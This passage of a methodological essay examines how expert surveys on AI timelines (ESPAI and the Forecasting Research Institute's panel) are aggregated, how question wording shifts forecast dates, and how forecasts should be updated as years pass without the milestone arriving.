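The last row also reflects his interpolating curves and his decision to join the two questions, so it doesn't test the median alone. Still, an equally weighted average of the HLMI and FAOL curves would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, because both curves are below 80% before 2110. The median reaches it in 2103, earlier than either curve. Since changing the fitted curves has little effect on the combined forecast, most of this difference must come from the median.

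### The two peaks in opinion about FAOL

Adamczewski also plotted the distribution of individual probabilities for FAOL in particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority are very low and a few are high. For 2080 and 2100, they form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, though a substantial minority are not. The HLMI answers are less lopsided and never split so clearly into two clusters.

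He describes opinion on FAOL as extremely polarised. But two clusters of probabilities can appear without two schools of thought, if people's dates are spread evenly over a long period and each person is fairly sure of their own date. Most people then give the milestone either a very high or a very low probability of having arrived by any given year. The raw answers fit this description. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers for FAOL were 40, 70 and 100 years, a fairly narrow range, while the answers for a 50% chance ran from 20 years at the 15th percentile to 200 at the 85th.

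Whatever the cause, the clusters make the median probability unstable. If 52 of 100 people say 98% and 48 say 2%, the median is 98%. If five of the 52 were replaced by people who say 2%, the median would fall to 2%, while the mean would fall only from about 52% to 47%. For a question such as "how likely is FAOL by 2100?", the mean is therefore much less sensitive than the median to who happened to reply.

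### Where averaging years and odds break down

Quantile averaging fails on the ESPAI data for the same reason that averaging the raw answers does. Adamczewski notes that the averaged forecast would take a practically infinite time to reach any given probability of the milestone. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier survey that also fitted gamma curves by least squares, shows a milder version of the problem. For two of its five scenarios, the mean time to a 10% chance was longer than the combined forecast's time to a 50% chance.

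The geometric mean of odds fails because some answers are 0% or 100%. Its advantage is that it distinguishes between small probabilities. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The averages are almost the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, although one forecast is ten times lower in the second pair. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

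A single forecast close enough to 0% can pull the combined probability arbitrarily close to 0%. If 99 people say 50% and one says 0.0001%, the combined probability is about 47%. If that one person says exactly 0%, their odds are zero, so the product of everyone's odds is zero and the combined probability is 0%. Similarly, a single forecast of 100% makes the combined probability 100%, and if the group includes forecasts of both 0% and 100%, the combined probability is undefined. In ESPAI, many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in nearly every year.

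Rounding adds another bias. Standard number formats can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so an extremely confident curve is treated as certain, while an equally doubtful one keeps its nonzero probability. Better software could fix the rounding, but it wouldn't change answers that respondents entered as exactly 0% or 100%.

One fix is winsorising, which replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. For instance, everything below 1% becomes 1% and everything above 99% becomes 99%. The choice of limit largely determines the result, so Adamczewski rejects the method for headline figures. He does use it for comparison, and finds that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers these limits extreme because the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% points. The comparison is informal,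 but it suggests that the mean gives little weight to differences between very confident answers.

### Which method is more accurate?

Mean aggregation is widely used and has a good record. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes the equally weighted linear pool as hard to beat in practice, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 judgement that most applications still focus on it.

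The main objection to averaging probabilities is that it makes the combined forecast too wide when well-calibrated forecasters disagree, as *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains in its review of the debate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Well-calibrated forecasters already give wide enough ranges, and averaging adds their disagreement to that width. If the forecasters are overconfident, the extra width may correct for that, and quantile averaging can leave the forecast too narrow.

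The averaging method also affects the shape of the combined forecast. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines two normal distributions, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives two peaks. Averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives a single peak at 2, which is four standard deviations from the first forecaster's centre and two from the second's. This compromise is sensible if the forecasters hold the same theory and made different measurement errors, but if they hold rival theories, the quantile average peaks at an outcome that both consider unlikely.

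Tests against real outcomes have given mixed results. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, quantile averaging did better than probability averaging on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites a 2017 study in which quantile averaging also beat linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

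However, *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which experts judged uncertain quantities and found that quantile averages were less statistically accurate than combinations of the experts' probabilities, though they were the narrowest and so the most informative. Quantile averages failed a standard test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, while accurate forecasts would fail in two or three by chance. Combinations that gave more weight to experts who performed well failed in three.

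Economic forecasters predict the same few numbers every quarter and soon learn how they did. AI researchers forecasting when HLMI will arrive have no comparable experience, so they seem more similar to Cooke's experts, and his result supports keeping the extra width that mean aggregation produces. Weighting experts by performance looks better still, but ESPAI weights every respondent equally.

The support for the median is mostly theoretical. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds it better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. ESPAI respondents read the same papers and react to the same product launches, so they are hardly independent, and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated about events decades away. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it only because it gives the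 same result in both directions.

The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is consistency. If every forecaster learns something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double. This isn't true of averaged probabilities. For example, forecasts of 10% and 90% average to 50%, or odds of 1. If both forecasters double their odds, their forecasts become 18% and 95%, which average to 56%, or odds of only 1.3. The geometric mean of odds is the yes-or-no form of the logarithmic pool, which did worse than quantile averaging in the 2017 study of biased forecasts. That result is weak evidence for ESPAI, where neither method works without first altering the extreme answers.

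HLMI has not happened yet, so we cannot test whether the mean or the median forecasts it more accurately. The mean suits a reader who wants a cautious probability and has no reason to trust one respondent over another, while the median suits a reader who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute pools its panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts about AI monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts. Most questions fix the date and ask for a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Experts give a median forecast and, on many questions, their 25th and 75th percentiles.

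The headline figure is the median of the experts' median forecasts, which was 18% for the work-hours question. The median of their 25th-percentile forecasts was 9%, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The researchers also build "pooled distributions", which combine each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. They describe these as the outcomes predicted by the average expert. A pooled distribution thus serves the same purpose as ESPAI's mean curve. Across all questions on which experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from within individual forecasts and 51% from differences between experts.

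ESPAI could report a similar split, but not simply by calculating variances, because the placeholder for "never" would dominate both parts of the calculation.

The panel uses averages instead of medians when experts divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts answer 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30%, and the total is 90%. On average, experts gave 23% to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

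### Showing disagreement

The published ESPAI graphs show a narrow 95% band around the mean curve, computed by repeatedly resampling the respondents. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. The number of HLMI answers almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, which would roughly halve the band's width if opinions were equally spread in both years. Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that the narrower band reflects the larger sample, not a convergence of views. They also plot a random selection of individual curves, which illustrates the disagreement but doesn't measure it.

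Adamczewski replaces the band with a shaded area that covers the middle half of respondents, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of their probabilities for each year. In his combined HLMI and FAOL forecast, the median probability by 2048 is 20%, and the middle half runs from 1% to 60%. By 2103, the median is 80% and the range is 25% to 100%. He chose the middle half because an area covering 95% of respondents would fill almost the entire graph.

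The shaded area can also be read horizontally, because the argument about medians applies to other percentiles too. A horizontal line at 50% crosses the area's upper edge at the year by which a quarter of respondents' curves have reached 50%, and its lower edge at the year by which three quarters have. Murphy and colleagues draw similar percentile lines for their panel's median forecasts and state that these lines "are not confidence intervals".

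To summarize the forecast in one sentence, Adamczewski recommends quoting two points, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single 50% year. These convey the uncertainty in the combined forecast but not the disagreement among respondents, so his fuller version adds the range covering the middle half of their individual forecasts. He also concedes that some of the spread between respondents comes from differences in how their questions were worded, and that the same person might have given a very different date if assigned another version.

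## How the wording of the question moves the answer

Two differences in wording change ESPAI's dates substantially. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far away as those given fixed probabilities. The 50% year for automating every occupation was also 69 years later than the 50% year for automating every task.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away for respondents given fixed years and 17 years away for those given fixed probabilities. More than 800 people answered each version, and all read the same definition. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups' answers and matches neither group. In the raw answers, the fixed-years group gave an average probability of about 39% at year 24, so the other group must have averaged about 61% for the combined curve to reach 50%.

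The raw medians for a 50% chance also differ by a factor of two, at 40 years and 20 years, so curve fitting doesn't create this gap.

The effect is just as plain for a single occupation. Adamczewski's plot of the raw answers about retail salespeople shows that about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing expected an even chance of automation by 2043 or sooner. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability for 2043 was 50%, so only about half of respondents expected at least an even chance by then.

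*Forecasting Transformative AI* objected that no statistical analysis had backed up the framing difference in the 2016 round. The difference recurred in the same direction in 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* estimates that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, slightly less than the 17-year gap for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023.

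Random assignment shows that the framing causes the gap, but not why. There are at least three plausible reasons:

- Asking how many years it will take to reach a 90% chance presupposes that the chance will get there. A doubter has to type "never" or an enormous number, whereas in the fixed-years framing they can simply type 0%.
- People may avoid extreme numbers of either kind. Reluctance to write 300 years makes fixed-probabilities answers earlier, and reluctance to write 99% makes fixed-years answers later.
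- The fixed-probabilities question attaches words to its numbers: a "small chance (10%)", an "even chance (50%)" and a "high chance (90%)". Some people may respond to the words and give the first year in which the milestone seems at all possible.

These are conjectures. To tell them apart, the organisers would have to remove the verbal labels or change the named years for a random subset of respondents. ESPAI has kept both nearly constant so that its rounds stay comparable.

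### Every task and every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger, and it appears in both framings. The median answers in 2023 were:

| The respondent was asked for | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
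| Probability within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

In the fixed-probabilities version of the question, the raw medians for a 50% chance are 50 years apart. The published gap is 69 years, partly because it also includes the fixed-years answers, where the date for FAOL depends on extending the curves far beyond the last answer. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but processing did not cause the difference between 30% and 2% at the same 20-year horizon.

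The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, it was 56 years, with HLMI at 2042 and FAOL at 2098.

The definitions, read literally, suggest the opposite order. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including tasks that nobody does for a living, while FAOL covers only occupations. If an occupation counts as one complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

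The known differences between the two blocks of questions might account for part of the gap:

| Difference | HLMI block | FAOL block | Probable effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about disruption | Assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" | None | Widens it |
| Questions asked just before | None about occupations | Dates for four occupations and for a job likely to be among the last automated | Probably widens it |
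| Last year in the fixed-years framing | 40 years | 50 years | Unclear |

The instruction alone is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years framing, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the instruction were the only cause, respondents would have to expect a major disruption to block HLMI in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise arrive within 20 years. Few people who expect that would give such short horizons for anything else.

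The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Respondents who have just named a job they expect to be among the last automated have a difficult example in mind when they answer the FAOL question. Respondents asked about "every task" get no such prompt and may think of typical tasks instead of the hardest one.

Respondents may also read more into "occupation" than the definition contains. They may associate a job with responsibility, judgement and the coordination of many tasks, or with employers, licences and unions. Thinking about employers, licences and unions brings in adoption, which the question excludes. Even professional readers have wrongly included adoption in FAOL.

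No published analysis of the survey has isolated any of these explanations. The 2023 data can't separate them, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had first answered the occupation questions, and none of them received the instruction about disruption. Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear to the survey team when they published the 2024 round in September 2026. A straightforward test would give the instruction to a random half of the respondents in each block and put the FAOL question before the occupation questions for a random half of those asked it.

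### Pool the versions or report them apart?

Grace and colleagues combine the two framings but report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski combines all four versions into one forecast, because he thinks readers will otherwise choose whichever date suits them. He checked 20 articles that cited the preprint on the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six reported only HLMI and one reported both. The sample is small, but if those six had each picked one of the two dates at random, all six would have picked the same one about 3% of the time.

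The omission matters because the two dates support different conclusions. A reader who sees only 2047 would not know that another random group from the same pool of researchers, asked seemingly the same question, gave a date in the next century.

Adamczewski combines the questions by pooling the individual curves for both and then taking the median. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so a simple pool would give the HLMI question 69% of the weight. He resamples the FAOL answers until the two questions count equally, so each FAOL answer counts about 2.2 times on average. Resampling adds no information, so the FAOL half of the pool is still only as precise as 774 answers allow.

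This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He suggests describing these as forecasts of when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations".

Equal weights are a reasonable default, but the size of each weight depends on how many versions the organisers happened to write. If they had added a third question about, say, "all economically valuable work", each question would get a third of the weight, and the date would move even though no researcher had changed their mind.

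The 2073 date also falls between the two groups' answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of the people asked about HLMI put the date for even odds at 2073 or earlier, while at least half of those asked about FAOL put it at 2093 or later. A median taken across both groups is therefore late for HLMI and early for FAOL.

Some would say this shows that researchers have no settled opinion to report. If a person would answer 2043 to one wording and 2093 to another, both answers may be improvised, and averaging them gives a precise date that nobody believes. Grace and colleagues similarly count the framing effects in their own results as evidence that even the aggregate answers may be a poor guide to the future. They also cite an extreme example from another survey, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending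 on the question's format. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of low-probability events.

Adamczewski grants that "purists" might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but considers this a rather philosophical objection. He argues that science routinely aggregates things that are alike in some ways and different in others, and that a survey has to do so to be useful. He adds that earlier analysts already pool answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, and that they would have to publish those separately too if conflicting answers were a reason not to pool.

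The comparison is only partly convincing. The two framings sample the same curve, so pooling them combines two flawed measurements of one belief. But HLMI and FAOL are defined differently. Someone who thinks an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks can consistently give them different dates, and for that person the pooled curve does not describe any event.

Even if the two questions describe the same event, averaging the answers cancels the wording effects only if they push in opposite directions. If every version leads people to give too late a date, the pooled date is also too late, and the HLMI answer alone would be closer to what they believe.

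Pooling also makes researchers appear to disagree more, because half of the weight is on a question whose wording leads to later dates. But most of the disagreement would remain without pooling. In the fixed-years framing, the mean probabilities for HLMI and FAOL within 20 years differ by 22 percentage points. Among people who answered the identical HLMI question, the 15th and 85th percentiles for the same 20-year period were 4% and 75%, a difference of 71 points.

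The pooled forecast is less misleading than the HLMI forecast alone for a reader who will remember only one. Separate dates are better for tracking changes between rounds, because each can be compared with earlier answers to the same wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, a difference that a pooled date would hide.

### Asking for a share of tasks

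The words "every" and "all" make both dates depend on the hardest case a respondent can think of. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, avoided this by asking what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly complete. It defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and separated them from jobs because a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

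| When | Median share of human tasks |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 21.5% |
| In 5 years | 40% |
| In 10 years | 60% |

Respondents gave a single number for each date, with no probabilities, so their answers can't produce a CDF or a 50% year. The answers also have no agreed unit, since writing a contract could count as one task or thirty. A rare task counts as much as one that occupies millions of people.

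The same survey also asked for dates in the fixed-probabilities framing, which allows a rough comparison. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI systems could collectively do half of all human tasks within 10 years. The shares in the table would reach 50% after about seven and a half years. The two formats roughly agree, although the same people answered both and may have tried to be consistent.

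The median time to an even chance was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%, so respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as everything before it. This may partly explain why the wording matters so much for HLMI and FAOL, which both require 100%.

Asking forecasters what AI can already do is also useful, because two people with different forecasts may disagree about that but agree on how fast AI is improving.

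### The dispute over the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A dispute about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows the risk of asking only one version of a question. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The survey report initially presented the average answers, 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, as the probabilities of those scenarios.

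In November 2025 the forum user Yarrow Bouchard published a critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard originally objected that respondents could not choose less progress than the survey's slow-progress scenario. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that making this the bottom of the scale could anchor people to faster progress.

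Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. But he agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it gave the percentages.

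Bouchard countered, correctly, that nobody can measure an anchoring effect from one version of a question. Without a test of a second version, the effect is plausible but unmeasured. Bouchard pointed to ESPAI, where changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by 69 years. That comparison is too simple, because the two blocks differ in more than one word, and Murphy disputes that tasks and occupations are equivalent. Murphy said the institute was running framing tests within the panel and would publish more about them later.

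The more serious problem, which emerged a few days later, was that the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. So the 23% was a forecast of a vote share. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The difference can be large, as the following example shows, adapted from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The vote share she should expect is

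0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the expected value, 36%, even though she believes 23%. An expert who shared her view of the panel but answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one forecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Some answers are probably vote shares and others probabilities, and titotal concludes that we can't be sure how to interpret the result.

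The institute corrected the report, which now presents the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a panel vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, another member of the team, added that asking about other people's votes helps separate a stubborn expert's own opinion from the panel's. He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the mistake, in one question out of 18, didn't invalidate the rest.

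titotal's proposed remedy is to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then to ask separately how the panel will vote. The second answer can be scored in 2030, and the first records what the expert believes about AI.

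## What the passing of time does to a forecast

The wording of ESPAI's HLMI question stays the same each round, but people answer it in a different year, and elapsed time alone changes the figures. In the 2016 round, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years away, in 2061. In the 2022 round, it was initially put at 37 years away, in 2059. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) called the timeline "about eight years shorter". When Grace and colleagues later compared the same two rounds, using a slightly reprocessed figure of 2060, they wrote that the expected date had moved only one year earlier.

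Both descriptions are arithmetically correct. They differ because they are based on different assumptions about what the 2022 figure would have been if nobody had changed their mind.

### Three baselines

There are three plausible answers:

- **Fixed date.** The 50% year stays at 2061, and the horizon shrinks by a year every year, to 39 years in 2022.
- **Fixed horizon.** The 50% point stays 45 years away, and the date recedes to 2067.
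- **No arrival.** The forecaster keeps her original curve but rules out the years that have already passed without HLMI.

A forecaster who gave HLMI some chance of arriving in the first six years has since learned that it didn't, so her forecast date shouldn't stay fixed the way it would for a scheduled event such as an eclipse. The no-arrival baseline updates her forecast on that information alone.

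The calculation uses her original CDF, F(t). The probability that HLMI arrives after year s but no later than year t is F(t) − F(s). The probability that it hasn't arrived by year s is 1 − F(s). Dividing the first by the second gives her updated probability:

F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

Suppose she imagines 100 equally likely futures, and HLMI arrives within six years in 6 of them. After six years without HLMI, 94 futures remain. Half of 94 is 47, so her new 50% year is her old 53% year, the year by which HLMI arrives in 6 + 47 = 53 of the original 100 futures.

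If F(s) is zero, the formula leaves every date unchanged, which is the fixed-date baseline. If the hazard (the yearly chance of arrival, given no arrival so far) is constant, the formula gives the fixed-horizon baseline. If the hazard is rising, the 50% year moves later by less than the time that has passed, and if it is falling, by more.

### The 2016 forecast, six years later

Grace and colleagues reported that the combined forecast in 2016 put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 9 years and 50% within 45 years. A gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 48 years matches both points almost exactly, giving 9.8% and 50.0%. Under this distribution, the chance of HLMI within the first six years is 6.1%.

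The old curve gives a 6.1% chance of HLMI within six years of the 2016 survey. If those six years pass without HLMI, the new 10% point is where the old curve reaches 15.5% (6.1% plus a tenth of the remaining 93.9%), which is 13.5 years after the survey. The new 50% point is where the old curve reaches 53.1%, 48.5 years after the survey.

| Expected in 2022 if opinion had not changed | 10% year | 50% year |
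|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 2025 | 2061 |
| No arrival | 2029–30 | 2064–65 |
| Fixed horizon | 2031 | 2067 |
| **Reported in 2022** | **2029** | **2060** |

The 10% year moved four years later, about as much as the no-arrival baseline moves it, so the change can be explained without growing doubt that HLMI could come soon. The 50% year hardly moved, but it is four or five years earlier than the baseline, so opinion does not seem to have stayed the same.

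The FAOL forecast moved the other way. In 2016, its 10% and 50% points were 20 and 122 years away. A gamma curve through those points has a nearly constant hazard, so six years without arrival would push its 50% year about five years later. The 50% year given in 2022 was 2164, about twenty years later than that. If researchers had become generally more optimistic between 2016 and 2022, we would expect both dates to be earlier than their baselines.

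Grace and colleagues note that the 50% estimates in 2023 were earlier than in 2016 but the 10% estimates were later. For HLMI, the 10% year went from 2025 to 2027. Correcting the 2016 forecast in the same way, for seven years without arrival, would have moved its 10% year from 2025 to about 2030, so the 2023 estimate was earlier than the corrected 2016 one.

Over a single year, the choice of baseline hardly matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the move from 2060 to 2047 as a 13-year shift in one year. That figure uses a fixed date as the baseline, and with a fixed horizon the shift is 14 years. The passing of a year can't explain a move that large, particularly since it pushes dates later and this forecast moved earlier.

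A survey in late 2019 falls between these cases. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that a new sample of researchers gave a 50% year of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were reanalysed with the same method. The paper interprets this as stability. Three years without arrival would push the date back by one or two years, so the result is close to the no-arrival baseline. However, the 2019 question set an easier standard than the 2016 HLMI question, since machines had to outperform the median worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks.

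They also asked the original HLMI question again to 49 people who had answered it in 2016. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. The fact that HLMI had not arrived between the surveys explains about two of those 14 years. Even if the group always placed HLMI the same number of years away, that would explain only three or four.

### Updating people and updating their average

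The calculation for 2016 treats the combined forecast as one person's curve, but it is an average of many different curves, which a single gamma distribution only approximates. Updating each respondent's curve and then averaging also gives a different result from updating the average.

The three imaginary respondents from the earlier comparison of ways to combine forecasts show how large the difference can be. The early one expected the milestone in about 7 years, the middle one in 20 and the late one in 50. Suppose six years pass and it hasn't arrived.

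| Years from the first survey | 10% point | 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| Original average | 4 | 19 |
| Update each respondent, then average | 8 | 21 |
| Update the average | 8 | 26 |

Updating the average forecast delays the 50% point by seven years, while updating each respondent's forecast separately delays it by only two. The early respondent had given a 43% chance that the milestone would arrive within six years, and the late respondent had given less than 1%. Updating the average therefore treats six years without the milestone as evidence for the late respondent's view and gives that view more weight. A new survey doesn't make this adjustment, because the early respondent still expects the milestone soon and the analysts give every answer equal weight.

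A reader who has adopted the average forecast as their own should therefore update that average. For judging whether a survey's respondents have changed their minds, the better baseline comes from updating each person's forecast first and then averaging.

That baseline is normally earlier, because people who gave a low chance for the first few years tend to expect later dates overall. It can't be earlier than the fixed date, since non-arrival never raises anyone's probability of arrival by a given year. For HLMI in 2022, the 50% baseline is therefore probably between 2061 and 2065, one to five years later than the reported 2060. An exact figure would require updating every 2016 respondent's curve. The 10% baseline may also be a little earlier than 2029, in which case the 2022 respondents were slightly more doubtful about the near term than the passage of time explains.

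Gamma curves also leave out the possibility that HLMI never arrives. Someone who gives HLMI a 70% chance of ever arriving has a 50% year at first. But once the years to which she had assigned 40% have passed without it, the chance she should give it of ever arriving is (70% − 40%) / 60%, or 50%. After that she has no 50% year at all, even though she has learned only that HLMI is not here yet.

### "Always twenty years away"

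A coherent forecaster can keep putting human-level AI about twenty years in the future indefinitely, even though this is a common complaint about AI forecasters and sounds like bad reasoning.

If the hazard is a constant h, then F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht), and the formula for no arrival becomes

F(t | not by s) = 1 − e^(−h(t − s)).

The right-hand side depends only on the time since s, so the forecast looks the same whenever it is made. The 50% horizon is ln 2 / h, so a horizon of twenty years means a chance of arrival of about 3.4% a year. Someone who believed this in 1950 would have given 1970 as the 50% date, and in 1970 would have given 1990, without contradicting herself.

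A forecaster's horizon can even grow as years pass without HLMI. Suppose she is split evenly between two theories, one giving HLMI a 10% chance of arriving each year and the other a 1% chance. Her 50% horizon is about 17 years. After six years without HLMI, her confidence in the faster theory has fallen from 50% to 36%, and her horizon is another 28 years. After twenty years, it is another 55. Her horizon grows because each year without HLMI is evidence for the slower theory, whereas a forecaster certain of a constant hazard would learn nothing from the wait.

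Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the complaint that human-level AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away, using 95 dated predictions made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year and measured how far ahead it was. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. They called the expert result weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They also tested the idea that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, and found that only 22% of the predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

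The division into experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained, they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was justified, not who made it. Some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions and counted those 10 to 25 years ahead:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
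|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He concluded that every group except "others" still favoured that range, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency is weakest among the mainstream AI researchers, who most resemble ESPAI's respondents.

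Even a strong cluster wouldn't show that anyone had been incoherent, because the predictions come mostly from different people in different decades and can't show whether individuals kept moving their dates. The predictions do bear on accuracy. If the chance of human-level AI had really been 3.4% a year from 1950, the chance of reaching 2010 without it would have been one in eight. That is low enough to give some reason to doubt that the yearly chance was so high throughout, but not low enough to rule it out.

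The complaint also fits the later evidence poorly. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* calls the complaint weak and gives a median date of 2042 for individual predictions made since 2000, which is well over twenty years ahead for most of them. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance within about 27 years. ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years in 2016 and within 24 years in 2023. The two surveys use different definitions, but the ESPAI rounds alone rule out a constant horizon.

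### Comparing the same calendar year

All these baselines for the 50% year depend on the shape of a curve. A simpler method is to compare across rounds the probability of HLMI by a fixed calendar year, such as 2050.

A coherent forecaster can't expect this probability to move in a particular direction. If she expected to give a lower figure next year, she would already have reason to lower it today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this property to test whether people update their beliefs rationally, without needing to know what information they received.

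The 2016 curve, for example, gives a 39.4% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 6.1% chance of HLMI by 2022. If HLMI arrived by 2022, the 2050 probability would rise to 100%. There was a 93.9% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the 2050 probability would fall to 35.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is again 39.4%.

A coherent forecaster can expect her 50% year to move, unlike her probability for a fixed year. Suppose an experiment next year will settle whether a certain approach works. If it works, which she thinks is 60% likely, HLMI will arrive in 2035. Otherwise it will arrive in 2100. Her 50% year is 2035 today. After the experiment it will be either 2035 or 2100, with a weighted average of 2061, so she expects it to move later by 26 years on average. Her probability that HLMI arrives by 2050 is 60% today, and its expected value after the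 experiment is also 60%.

The calendar-year probability needs a correction because researchers can only answer a new survey about when HLMI will arrive if it hasn't arrived yet. Repeated surveys therefore never record the jump to 100%, only the small declines that balance it. Augenblick and Rabin describe a similar case, in which a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If there is a 50% chance of a gaffe on each of the last three days, an observer's probability of victory starts at one in eight, doubles after each day without a gaffe, and drops to zero after a gaffe. Anyone who looked only at campaigns without gaffes would see beliefs drift upwards and might wrongly suspect a bias.

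For the 2016 forecast, the correction for 2050 is about four percentage points over six years. The no-arrival formula gives this correction from only two values on the old curve, F(s) and F(t). Correcting the 50% year also requires the curve's slope near 50%.

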